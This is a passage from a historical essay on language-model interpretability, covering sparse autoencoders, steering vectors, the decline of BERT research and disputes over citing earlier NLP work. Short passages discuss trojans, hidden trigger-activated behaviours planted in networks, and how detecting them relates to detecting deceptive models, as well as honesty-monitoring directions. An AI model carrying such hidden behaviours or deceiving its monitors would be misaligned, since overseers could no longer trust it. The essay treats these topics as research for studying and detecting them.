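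This approach is known as sparse coding or dictionary learning. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed it in the 1990s to explain how the brain processes images.

### From word vectors to BERT

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied almost exactly this objective to word vectors in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015). They added a small penalty on the size of the directions to stop them from growing longer while the weights shrink. One of their sources was GloVe, which derives each word's vector from the words that appear near it. They turned GloVe's 300 numbers per word into 3,000, of which 91% were zero.

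Faruqui and colleagues tested whether the new dimensions had clear meanings by showing judges five words at a time. Four of the words scored highest on one dimension, and the judge had to pick out the fifth. Accuracy averaged 57% for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones. But the researchers emphasised performance more. Across tasks such as classifying news and film reviews, the sparse vectors scored 4.2 points higher on average.

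A year later, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, described the senses of a word as lying in "linear superposition" within its vector. For "tie", this means:

vector for "tie" ≈ α₁ × (clothing sense) + α₂ × (drawn match sense) + …

Their theory predicts that each α is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into invented words and training new vectors for these. With 1,000 merged pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted ones, where 1 means the same direction. The average was still 0.77 when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary.

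They then used sparse coding to find the senses without labels, allowing each word at most five of about 2,000 directions. The directions for "tie" included one near "trousers" and "blouse", one near "scoreline" and "equaliser", and one near "wires" and "cables". Another, near "operatic" and "soprano", was a mistake. About 100 of the 2,000 directions seemed to have no meaning. The method did about as well as non-native speakers of English at picking out a word's true senses from a list of 20.

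Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, used a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. This one did so through a hidden layer of 1,000 units, only a few of which were meant to be active at once. Once trained, it computes the weights for a new vector in one step, whereas sparse coding has to solve a minimisation problem for each vector. The researchers tried the sparsity penalty above but got more coherent dimensions with one that pushed each unit's value towards 0 or 1.

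They used the same five-word test, in which guessing would give 20%:

| Word vectors | Original | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

Faruqui and colleagues' method did much worse in the SPINE paper than in their own study, but they had picked the dimensions whose values varied most, while Subramanian and colleagues sampled dimensions at random for SPINE. The SPINE paper also mentions plans to study sparsity in the hidden layers of more sophisticated networks.

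Others in NLP continued this work. *xSense* (2018) treated the output weights of a sparse autoencoder as a dictionary of word senses and linked them to the directions of Arora and colleagues. *Word Equations* (2020) used directions with readable names and expressed "carbon" as 0.79 × "nitrogen" + 0.3 × "fossil" + 0.13 × "wood", plus other terms.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues moved from word vectors to BERT's activations, learning a single dictionary for all the layers of the smaller BERT. Olshausen was a co-author, so the idea also reached language models directly from neuroscience.

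One direction came to represent "left" as a verb, as in "the church left". At layer 0 it did not separate the verb from other uses, but by layer 4 a classifier using only this direction's weight had an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Another direction responded to converted measurements, such as inches followed by centimetres in brackets. None of its top 200 examples at layer 6 had this pattern, but 95.5% of those at layer 10 did. A third responded to repeated text, a finding reported months before Anthropic described induction heads.

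Yun and colleagues tested their interpretations by changing the input text. One direction responded to strings of adjectives. Replacing positive adjectives with negative ones lowered its weight from 9.5 to 8.2, and an unrelated sentence lowered it to zero. These tests show what the direction responds to, but Yun and colleagues did not change BERT's activations, so they could not tell whether BERT used the direction.

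### Sparse autoencoders in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two decoder-only models with 70 and 410 million parameters. Several of them worked at AI safety organisations, and they hoped to reduce the risk of AI systems that deceive people. Their autoencoder computes:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

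reconstruction of x = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of M are the directions, which researchers now usually call features. The training objective was the one given above, so the mathematics was close to that of Faruqui and colleagues.

The evaluation was newer. GPT-4 read texts that activated a feature and described the feature. A language model then used that description to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so not all of them had a good description. On average, features in the early layers scored well above single neurons and directions from older statistical methods. The advantage over one of those methods disappeared by layer 4, and in the last layer the features scored little better than any of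 them.

Cunningham and colleagues also intervened on the model, using the indirect object task from the circuit study by Wang and colleagues. They patched only selected features:

new activation = old activation + sum over selected features of (c in the other run − c in this run) × f

Patching dictionary features took fewer patches to bring the model's predictions close to those for the other prompt than patching along principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. In another test, removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token.

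In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied the 512 feed-forward neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations, over 500,000 times as many as Subramanian and colleagues had used. The dictionary they examined most closely had 4,096 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Fixing a feature at a high value made the model write the kind of text that the feature represented. In 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features.

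These studies therefore added interventions and a far larger scale to an existing method. They were not independent rediscoveries of that method. Cunningham and colleagues describe their approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues, and cite Vig and colleagues for activation patching. Yun and colleagues had cited Faruqui and Arora, and Arora and colleagues had said Faruqui's work inspired theirs. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites Arora's paper and acknowledges feedback from Yun and Olshausen.

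Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's results set off a wave of work on sparse autoencoders, although NLP researchers had long been interested in sparse representations.

### Superposition and entanglement

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the safety-motivated community its main reason to try sparse autoencoders. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 perpendicular directions. A network can represent more than 512 features in that space if their directions aren't all perpendicular, but the features then interfere with one another. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks represented more features than they had dimensions when each feature was rarely active, since few features then interfered at once.

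One critic within the safety-motivated community argued in 2023 that much of this research repeated older work under new names. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described "entanglement" by 2012, where information about separate properties is mixed together across a network's neurons. A large literature on "disentangling" these properties followed. Simon Thorpe had studied how a set of neurons could represent more concepts than there were neurons in 1989, and Arora and colleagues had already used the word "superposition".

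Entanglement and superposition overlap but are different ideas. Suppose two neurons represent colour along the direction (1, 1) and size along the direction (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both properties, so the properties are entangled. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. If the same two neurons also represent shape, no rotation can give all three properties their own axis. This is superposition, and separating the properties requires a dictionary with more directions than neurons. Superposition is thus one cause of entanglement, and the 2022 paper gave an account of when it arises.

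The overlap with Arora and colleagues' work is much greater, since they used sparse coding to recover 2,000 directions from 300-dimensional word vectors. But a word's vector is the same in every sentence, so the vector for "tie" has to combine all the word's senses. A transformer's activation depends on the context, so the clothing sense can be active without the others.

The criticism about citations is fairer for the early work. In 2020, Olah and colleagues mentioned research on entanglement without citing any of it, but the 2022 paper discussed earlier work much more thoroughly.

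### From word arithmetic to steering

Steering vectors also have a precedent in word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues popularised arithmetic such as:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace arithmetic on word vectors to studies of word meaning from 2009 to 2012 and see its influence in steering vectors. But this arithmetic only finds another word, whereas steering changes what a model does while it is running. Radford and colleagues did the latter in 2017, when they fixed a neuron's value to control the sentiment of generated reviews.

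Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, found a separate vector for each sentence they wanted GPT-2 to write. They kept the model's weights fixed, added a vector z to its activations, and adjusted z by gradient descent to maximise:

sum over tokens of log P(token | earlier tokens, z)

Given the resulting vector, GPT-2 reproduced the sentence almost perfectly, with a BLEU score above 99. This shows how much a single vector can control the output, but finding that vector requires already having the sentence. A second experiment was closer to later steering. To make a negative review positive, the researchers subtracted the average vector for negative reviews from the average for positive ones and added the difference to the review's vector. The results were comparable to those of systems built for that task.

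Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, removed the optimisation. They ran GPT-2 on two contrasting prompts and subtracted the activations at one layer:

steering vector = activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate"

new activations = old activations + α × steering vector

This takes only two short runs of the model and no target sentence. Adding the vector changed the sentiment or topic of new text and largely preserved the model's performance on unrelated text. The researcher still had to choose the layer and α.

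Turner and colleagues cited Subramani's study as earlier work that had learned its vectors. The term "steering vector" and the practice of adding one to a frozen model's activations were therefore at least a year old. Turner and colleagues contributed an easier way to obtain a vector for a general property. Missing citations caused more dispute over representation engineering, a related approach from 2023.

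### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

Researchers can also steer a model with the features of a sparse autoencoder, but simpler methods often do as well or better. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. In one benchmark for controlling which language Llama 3.1 answered in, steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on sparse features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

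Classification comparisons have a similar problem. Sparse features looked better than ordinary activations in some studies, but part of the advantage disappeared when the probe on ordinary activations could also combine information from all the tokens. Newer designs fix some technical faults, such as the shrinkage that turned 5f₃ into 4.95f₃ in the example above.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov attributed part of the trouble with steering to the usual way of choosing features, which is to look at the texts that activate them. They found that features with a clear pattern in the input rarely also had a clear effect on the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that need labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues had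 already suspected that features in later layers are often best explained by their effect on the output.

Researchers with roots in academic NLP did this work. By then, their contributions included testing and improving a method that the mechanistic interpretability community had made popular. In a 2026 reproducibility challenge, BlackboxNLP cited the work as an encouraging example of what careful methods can achieve, but also listed sparse autoencoders among the methods that researchers have questioned.

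Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe to detect a known property. To control a model, they recommend trying simple steering vectors before training an autoencoder. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders for discovering properties that researchers have not specified in advance. Yun and colleagues gave the same reason for applying dictionary learning to BERT in 2021, since a probe can only test for structure that a researcher already has in mind.

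## Why did research on BERT decline?

Most early studies of probes, attention heads and sparse directions in transformers examined BERT, while most later ones examine decoder-only models. In 2019, as Kovaleva and colleagues noted, BERT-based models led the rankings on SQuAD, a question-answering test, and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Anyone working on such tasks therefore had a practical reason to find out how BERT did them.

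### BERTology at its height

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed over 150 studies of BERT and attributed their number partly to the model's size. Training many variants of BERT to compare them was too expensive for most researchers, so they examined the finished model instead.

Some findings had wide support. Information about grammar was most prominent in the middle layers. The last layers were the most specialised for the training task and changed most during fine-tuning. No single attention head contained a whole parse tree. BERT was also larger than it needed to be, and one version 7.5 times smaller kept 96% of BERT's average score.

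Other findings conflicted. Tenney and colleagues had found parts of speech in the early layers, while another group, using different tests, found them in the middle layers. Researchers using probes found plenty of grammatical information in BERT, yet in one study its predictions stayed the same after the researcher shuffled the words or removed the subject. Rogers and colleagues thought this was most likely because BERT did not need its grammatical knowledge for these tasks, since extra training in parsing had made little difference to its performance on others. Researchers could also identify names well with probes, but replacing the names in a coreference test changed 85% of BERT's predictions.

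Rogers and colleagues considered it largely an open question which of the knowledge encoded in BERT is used to make predictions. Far fewer papers had studied this than had studied what knowledge BERT encodes. Rogers and colleagues recommended amnesic probing and pruning, which both intervene on the model. They also wanted harder tests of reasoning and broader tests of linguistic ability.

Much of "A Primer in BERTology" is about training BERT better or making it smaller. That research was useful only as long as people kept building on BERT.

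### Why researchers changed models

By the time Rogers and colleagues finished the primer, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, compared with 110 million in the smaller version of BERT. GPT-3 also changed how people used language models. To apply BERT to a task, an engineer usually added an output layer and fine-tuned the model on labelled examples, which produced a separate version for each task. With GPT-3, a user could describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and read the answer in the model's continuation. ChatGPT brought prompting to the general public in November 2022.

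Prompting also made some analyses simpler. With a fine-tuned BERT, researchers had to separate what the model had learned in pretraining from what fine-tuning had added. A prompted model has the same weights for every task, and its answer is always a next token. Researchers can therefore test grammar, arithmetic and factual recall the same way, by comparing the scores of two possible tokens.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so outside researchers could not patch its activations. They worked on GPT-2 and other small open models until 2023, when Meta gave them access to the weights of its much more capable Llama models.

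The timing suggests that chat models and open weights mattered more than GPT-3 alone. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted 80,814 papers from the main tracks of five AI conferences by topic. At the ACL's annual conference, the topic "large language models" grew from 5 papers in 2022, two years after GPT-3, to 447 in 2025. "Pre-trained language models", a common term for BERT and its relatives, peaked in 2021. The vocabulary was also changing, so these counts exaggerate how suddenly researchers switched models.

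### Why decoder-only models suit patching

If a researcher changes "keys" to "key" in "The keys to the cabinet", a decoder-only model's vector at "The" stays the same. The change can only affect vectors from that word onwards, including the one at the position where the model predicts the verb.

In BERT, the corresponding test hides the verb in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". Changing "keys" can alter the vectors at every position from the first layer onwards, and information about the subject's number could reach the verb through "table", which comes after it. Patching still works, as Vig and Geiger showed in 2020, but there are more routes to check.

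Projecting activations onto the vocabulary is also easier. A decoder-only model learns to predict a token at every position, whereas BERT's training only scores its predictions at the 15% of positions selected for the task. There is a second difference, in the normalisation steps. BERT normalises the running total after each attention or feed-forward block, while GPT-2 and most later models normalise only what the block reads:

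BERT: new vector = normalise(old vector + block output)

GPT-2: new vector = old vector + block output, where the block reads normalise(old vector)

In GPT-2, a block's output therefore stays in the sum unchanged until the final normalisation, whereas in BERT every later block rescales it. Ferrando and colleagues explain that early transformers generally normalised after each block, while modern ones normalise before it. This advantage comes from GPT-2's newer design, not from the direction in which it processes text.

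### Which methods carried over?

Probes, control tasks, null-space projection and dictionary learning work on both encoders and decoder-only models. Ferrando and colleagues focus on decoder-only models in their primer, but write that most of what they present also applies to encoders.

The findings themselves transfer less well to other architectures. At BlackboxNLP (2023), Dmitry Nikolaev and Sebastian Padó observed that existing work had focused overwhelmingly on encoders and on single words. They adapted the structural probe to the meanings of whole sentences and applied it to encoder, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models. These families differed substantially in how well the probe worked and how the results changed from layer to layer, while model size made little difference.

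Even models closely related to BERT could differ from it. At BlackboxNLP (2021), Mohsen Fayyaz and colleagues reported that linguistic information was concentrated in ELECTRA's deeper layers and XLNet's earlier ones. The agreement about middle layers therefore applies mainly to BERT. Fayyaz and colleagues also warned against locating information by learning a weight for each layer, because vectors can be longer in some layers than in others, which distorts the weights. Tenney and colleagues had used this method as one of their two measures for BERT's pipeline.

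Other methods depended on BERT reading in both directions. One from 2020, described by Rogers and colleagues, recovers sentence structure without training a probe. It measures how much each word affects BERT's prediction of every other word. In a decoder-only model, later words can't affect the predictions of earlier ones, so half of these measurements would be zero. In tests that hide a word in the middle of a sentence, a decoder-only model also can't use the words after it to predict it.

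Probing for a word's grammatical role also changes with decoder-only models. In "I saw her duck under the table", the last three words show that "duck" is a verb. BERT's vector at "duck" can include that information, but a decoder-only model computes its vector there using only the words up to "duck". If a probe labels "duck" as a noun, that may be because the vector lacks information from the later words.

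### Counting the shift

The titles of papers at the BlackboxNLP workshop give a rough measure of the change:

| Year | Papers | "BERT" in the title | "LLM" or "large language model" in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 43 | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 | 29 | 3 | 4 |
| 2025 | 32 | 1 | 13 |

(The 2021 figure includes one title with "BERToids", and the 2025 total includes four papers from a shared task.)

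The 2019 BlackboxNLP workshop took place ten months after BERT appeared, and many of its papers were still about recurrent networks and word vectors. In 2021, 17 of the workshop's 43 papers mentioned BERT or its variant RoBERTa in the title or abstract. Two abstracts mentioned GPT-2 and none mentioned GPT-3. The decline was visible by 2023, when only three of the first 19 papers in the workshop's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* mentioned either BERT or RoBERTa in the title or abstract.

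Only one paper in BlackboxNLP (2025) has "BERT" in its title, which begins "From BERT to LLMs". The paper compares how well models predict Chinese classifiers, the words that come between a number and a noun. The choice of classifier depends on the noun after it, which BERT can use in its prediction and a decoder-only model can't, so the older design has an advantage on this task.

The rise of "LLM" in titles partly reflects a change of name. In 2021, Michael Hanna and David Mareček used "LLM" for models "such as BERT". Two years later, Judith Sieker and Sina Zarrieß tested four variants of BERT and described the results as findings about LLMs. Titles are therefore better evidence that researchers stopped writing about BERT than of exactly when they took up decoder-only models.

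Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, when the topic appeared at three of their five conferences. The conferences were growing, but the topic's share of papers still rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%. They observe that no analogous topic shrank as this one grew. However, they report no figures for BERT and leave out workshops such as BlackboxNLP, so their data can't show whether mechanistic interpretability replaced BERTology.

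Research on BERT can decline while people continue to use it. The study itself extracted its topics with KeyBERT, a tool that uses BERT to find the phrases closest in meaning to a document.

### What happened to the linguistic questions?

Some researchers now ask the old questions about newer models. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of speech in Llama-3-8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as the smaller version of BERT. They used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features and English texts in which linguists had labelled each of about 252,000 words and punctuation marks with one of 17 parts of speech.

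They trained a linear probe to recognise each part of speech from the active features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe. For the top k features, they calculated:

coverage = words of that type with at least one of the k features active / all words of that type

The smallest k with a coverage of at least 95% served as the size of the group of features for that part of speech.

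The probes recognised most parts of speech well, especially punctuation and small, fixed classes such as determiners. Among the larger classes, they did best on nouns and verbs. Each part of speech corresponded to a compact group of features rather than a single one. Some groups were much larger than others, and related parts of speech shared features. The groups remained stable on sentences the researchers had not used to find them.

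Coverage alone could be misleading, because a feature active on nearly every word would cover any part of speech. Bondielli and colleagues therefore also measured how often each group was active on other kinds of words. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses random labels, and concluded that the probes were not simply memorising words.

These tests are correlational, so they don't show whether the model uses the information. The study also covers only layer 30, near the end of the model, so it can't show whether Llama has anything like BERT's order of layers. For words split into several tokens, Bondielli and colleagues used the activation at the first token, before the model had read the rest of the word. This could make some parts of speech harder to recognise than they would be in BERT.

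Kryvosheieva and colleagues went further towards finding out what a model uses by switching off the units that respond to grammatical agreement in seven open models. Studies of particular linguistic phenomena now make up a smaller part of the field, at least at BlackboxNLP. About ten of the 43 titles in 2021 refer to such a phenomenon, such as metaphor or negation, as do eight of the 29 in 2023. In 2025 only three or four of the 32 do, including papers on prepositional phrases and ambiguous plurals. Others from that year are about privacy, arithmetic, or prompts that get around a model's safety training. These counts depend on how one classifies a title, and linguistic studies may have moved to other venues.

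### Did BERTology end, or change its name?

BERTology has arguably ended, because few researchers still add to the detailed account it tried to build of one family of models, including how to train and compress them. Work on Llama or Gemma does not directly continue that account, since results about layers can differ even between BERT and its relatives. The share of paper titles about specific linguistic phenomena has also fallen.

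But many of the people and methods carried over. Yonatan Belinkov helped organise all four BlackboxNLP workshops in the table. Bondielli and colleagues used probes and a control task from 2019 to study features from a method that became popular in 2023. BlackboxNLP's list of topics for 2025 begins with mechanistic interpretability but still includes probing for linguistic properties. Researchers who patch activations in decoder-only models are working on the question that Rogers and colleagues left open in 2020.

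The second reading fits the evidence better for the methods and the research community, but it is less convincing for the linguistic programme, which survived on a smaller scale. The move away from BERT also made results harder to compare. Rogers and colleagues could compare 150 studies because nearly all of them examined BERT, whereas two recent papers may disagree because one studied GPT-2 and the other Gemma.

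## Was earlier work ignored, and did it matter?

By 2023 the safety-motivated community was training probes, patching activations and searching for sparse directions in language models. NLP researchers had already published work of all three kinds, and several complained publicly that the newcomers had not engaged with it. But the longest list of complaints came from Stephen Casper, a member of the safety-motivated community who had co-written a broad survey of interpretability research.

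### Casper's complaints

Casper argued in 2023 that the community had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of research. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects rather than focus much on reading. His survey gives some idea of what they might miss. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and safety-motivated researchers had done a significant part of the work in only four.

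The claim about advice rests on Casper's recollection, but Saphra and Wiegreffe offer some written evidence for it. They point out that popular tutorials and guides often begin their review of language model research with work from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer could work through one of these without learning about the main debates over probing and attention.

Casper's broadest example was program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a given specification. To reverse engineer a network, a researcher guesses which algorithm it uses, then tests the guess. Casper thought the guessing was much like program synthesis, a mature field whose methods were known to fail on large problems. On a toy task such as modular addition, a person can write the program by hand, so success there gives little reason to expect success on tasks where nobody can. Casper wanted researchers to automate the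 guessing, starting from existing methods that turn networks into decision trees or short programs. He admitted these had not scaled well either.

Another example was the softmax linear unit, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to make single neurons easier to interpret. It multiplies each neuron's value by a softmax weight, which depends on all the neurons in the layer:

new value of neuron i = xᵢ × softmax(x)ᵢ

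The technique changes the values of three neurons from 4, 1 and 1 to about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05, so the strongest one suppresses the others. This is a kind of lateral inhibition, and the vision network AlexNet had used another kind in 2012. Casper thought Anthropic's brief discussion of earlier work made the technique look newer than it was.

### Contrast-consistent search

Casper also criticised contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022. It tries to find out from a model's activations which statements are true, without any labelled examples. The researcher takes a yes-or-no question and writes two versions of it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A linear probe reads the activations for each version and gives a probability that the text is true. If p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities, training minimises:

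(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term makes the two answers consistent, since exactly one version should be true. The second stops the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5, which would be consistent but useless. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation for each ending, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "Yes".

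Casper had two objections, which he called nitpicks. He would have named the method "contrastive probing", because Burns and colleagues used a probe without discussing the literature on probes, in which others had already trained probes without labels. He also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs with one true and one false statement. But the researcher doesn't need to know which statement is true, so the second objection doesn't affect the method's main selling point.

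The first objection matters more in practice. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair would give a low total. One such property is whether a character mentioned in the question would agree with the answer. NLP researchers had spent years studying probes that succeed for the wrong reason, and had developed control tasks and interventions to detect them. Someone who recognises the method as a probe will know to look for such tests.

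### Complaints from NLP researchers

Later in 2023, Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced representation engineering. They gave a model contrasting prompts, for example about honesty and dishonesty, and looked for a direction that separated the resulting activations. They used such directions to monitor a model, which resembles linear probing, and to change its behaviour, which resembles using a steering vector.

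On social media, Yonatan Belinkov welcomed the work as important but complained that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who reprint this and other remarks with permission, report that the missing work included direct precedents and improved baselines. Omitting baselines is a scientific problem as well as a discourtesy, because readers can't tell whether a new method is better than an old one.

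Others were more sarcastic. Jacob Andreas said in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, who had led the work on null-space projection, wrote that many of the claims in one post had already been published, apart from "the autoencoder bit", which he suspected was unnecessary for many of the findings. He added that this neglect of earlier work was "not atypical". He didn't name the post in the remark, but his mention of an autoencoder suggests that it was about sparse features.

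Michael Saxon complained that many people studying large language models did not engage meaningfully with ACL research, and partly blamed publication rules that discouraged junior researchers from sharing early drafts. In 2024 Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community "rediscover" that activations can lie on curved surfaces with complicated shapes.

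These remarks show that several NLP researchers were annoyed, but most are too short to check. Yoav Artzi's can be checked because he named a precedent, an example about Florida in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. He also conceded that newer models probably had the ability in question to a much greater degree. Showing that an old result holds in a far stronger model can be worth publishing if the researchers say what was already known.

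### How others replied

Some readers agreed with Casper's list. One saw the same habit in safety research on learning human values, and suggested that causal scrubbing was another example because it was so close to Geiger, Icard and Potts's work on causal abstraction. A newcomer who had just spent a week skimming the wider literature on explainable AI found the list timely.

Others thought Casper had exaggerated. One commenter thought it possible but far from obvious that mechanistic interpretability needs program synthesis, and said "reinventing" was much too strong a word. They also pointed out that toy problems have often led to theories that work on real ones. Casper accepted this in general, but replied that he had seen no clear trend towards competitive practical tools in six years of circuits research. Another commenter argued that reframing and even reinventing ideas can be valuable,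 and that Casper had attacked a weak version of that view.

Reinvention can be useful, because a group that starts afresh may avoid assumptions that everyone else shares, and two groups that reach the same result independently give better evidence for it than one. The logit lens is a possible example. But reinvention only helps in these ways if someone eventually compares the two versions, which requires knowing that both exist.

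Another disagreement was about trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network during training and can set off with a trigger. Casper considered detecting trojans almost the same technical problem as detecting a deceptive model. A commenter replied that deception is much harder to define, and that a deceptive model might not behave very differently from an honest one. Casper didn't really count the connection between trojans and deception as a blind spot, because he thought many safety researchers already understood it.

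A better defence of the circuits researchers is that they started in computer vision, where their approach was new. Olah recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain who had lost patience with saliency maps and told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name for the work that would persuade such sceptics to take a second look. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the approach was new in computer vision, but not in the study of language models, so this defence applies much better to the 2020 work than to later work.

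Members of the newer community could also say that they wanted a different kind of explanation. In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report that the field's proponents claimed deeper insight from their detailed, mechanistic accounts, but they name nobody who argued this. Anthropic made a version of the argument in its first paper on transformers in 2021, contrasting an end-to-end account of a mechanism with descriptions of attention patterns. This fairly describes how that paper differs from most BERTology, but it works less well as a contrast with Geiger and colleagues, who had been testing whether networks follow specific algorithms since 2020. In any case, a difference in goals is a reason to discuss the earlier work and explain how it falls short.

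### What Anthropic's researchers cited

Four Anthropic papers from 2021 to 2023 did much to shape the safety-motivated community's research on language models. Their discussions of earlier work are a more reliable test of the complaints than the remarks on social media.

The 2021 paper covered earlier work better than its critics might expect, with one section on studies of attention heads and another on BERTology in general. The researchers recommended the 2020 survey by Rogers and colleagues as "fantastic" and said they could not do justice to the whole field. They said they mostly left probing aside because their models had only attention layers, they had decided not to study the residual stream directly, and they preferred to work up from the mechanism instead of testing for properties chosen in advance.

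They also discussed the dispute over whether attention explains predictions, and used induction heads to show how both sides could be right. An induction head's attention pattern correctly shows which token it is copying, but not that it relies on an earlier head to find that token. They added that a saliency method might also miss this dependence, because the gradient is small when an attention weight is already close to its maximum.

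In their 2022 paper on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues referred readers to this earlier discussion and cited five works on attention heads, including Clark's and Voita's studies. They also discussed a result from academic NLP that seemed to count against them. Joe O'Connor and Jacob Andreas had found that keeping only the nouns in a model's context could improve its predictions, whereas induction heads should depend on the exact sequence of words. Olsson and colleagues replied that this happened only when the model was retrained on the altered text, and that the differences were small.

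The induction heads paper has 51 references but cites none of the causal studies by Vig, Geiger or Finlayson and their colleagues, although some of its main evidence came from switching off heads. It also doesn't cite Yun and colleagues, who had found a direction in BERT that responded to repeated text. These are real gaps, but the earlier studies had neither described induction heads nor explained how they work.

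The clearest omission is in the September 2022 version of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of two separate origins for the idea of superposition in neural networks: the discovery of neurons with several meanings in vision models, and a 2019 paper about storing several whole models in one set of weights. Their 57 references do not include Arora and colleagues, who had described word senses as lying in "linear superposition" in 2016. They also omit Faruqui, Subramanian and Yun and their respective colleagues, who had all looked for sparse directions in language representations. The web version appears to credit Arora and colleagues, so Anthropic probably corrected at least that omission.

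The 2022 paper was not careless about earlier work in general. Elhage and colleagues cited the neuroscientists who developed sparse coding, Mikolov's word arithmetic, the OpenAI sentiment neuron and a later paper that questioned it. In 2023 an anonymous critic on social media accused Anthropic of failing to ground its research in existing topics such as compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from a small number of measurements. Yet the 2022 paper has a section on exactly this. It uses a known result that, to recover a vector with n entries of which only k are non-zero, the number of measurements must be at least of the order of:

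k × log(n / k)

Elhage and colleagues used this to set an upper limit on how many features a network of a given size can hold in superposition. They also thanked Piotr Indyk and Alex Dimakis, who had both written papers on the subject, for discussing the results. The paper drew on mathematics, neuroscience and vision research, so its omission was quite narrow. It missed the NLP studies that had already applied sparse coding to language.

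By October 2023 that gap had closed. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues placed their sparse autoencoders in "a longer tradition" and credited Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun. But they compared their features with neurons from Anthropic's earlier research, an OpenAI study of an image-and-text model, and recent work on sparse autoencoders and probes. They did not include older NLP studies of single neurons in translation models and other networks, such as the one by Bau and colleagues.

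Anthropic's researchers were also in touch with academic NLP. Samuel Bowman, who had compared trained and random networks in 2018, corresponded with them about the 2021 paper and the one on induction heads. Percy Liang, who had helped invent control tasks, corresponded with them about the induction heads paper. So the charge that Anthropic ignored NLP research is too strong, at least for these papers. But they are among the community's most polished work, so they can't show how well people who wrote ordinary forum posts knew the literature.

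### Did NLP researchers cite the circuits work?

Geva and colleagues cited Anthropic's 2021 paper the following year, but they credited their own earlier work, not the logit lens, for the projection that both use. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the discovery of induction heads excited NLP researchers, many of whom had been unaware of the mechanistic interpretability community growing on forums and chat servers.

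These examples show that each field sometimes failed to credit the other, but not how often. NLP researchers had a better excuse, because their own papers were free to read and easy to search, whereas an academic searching the usual databases for mechanistic interpretability would have found little. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science for papers that mentioned both mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, they found only 23 for 2024.

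They also found, as Casper had warned, that separate vocabularies hide related work. Many relevant papers did not use the term "mechanistic", and searching for that term alone returned research from biology and physics. Probing was a particular problem because it long predated the label and only later came to count as a mechanistic method.

### Lost credit, repeated errors, wasted effort

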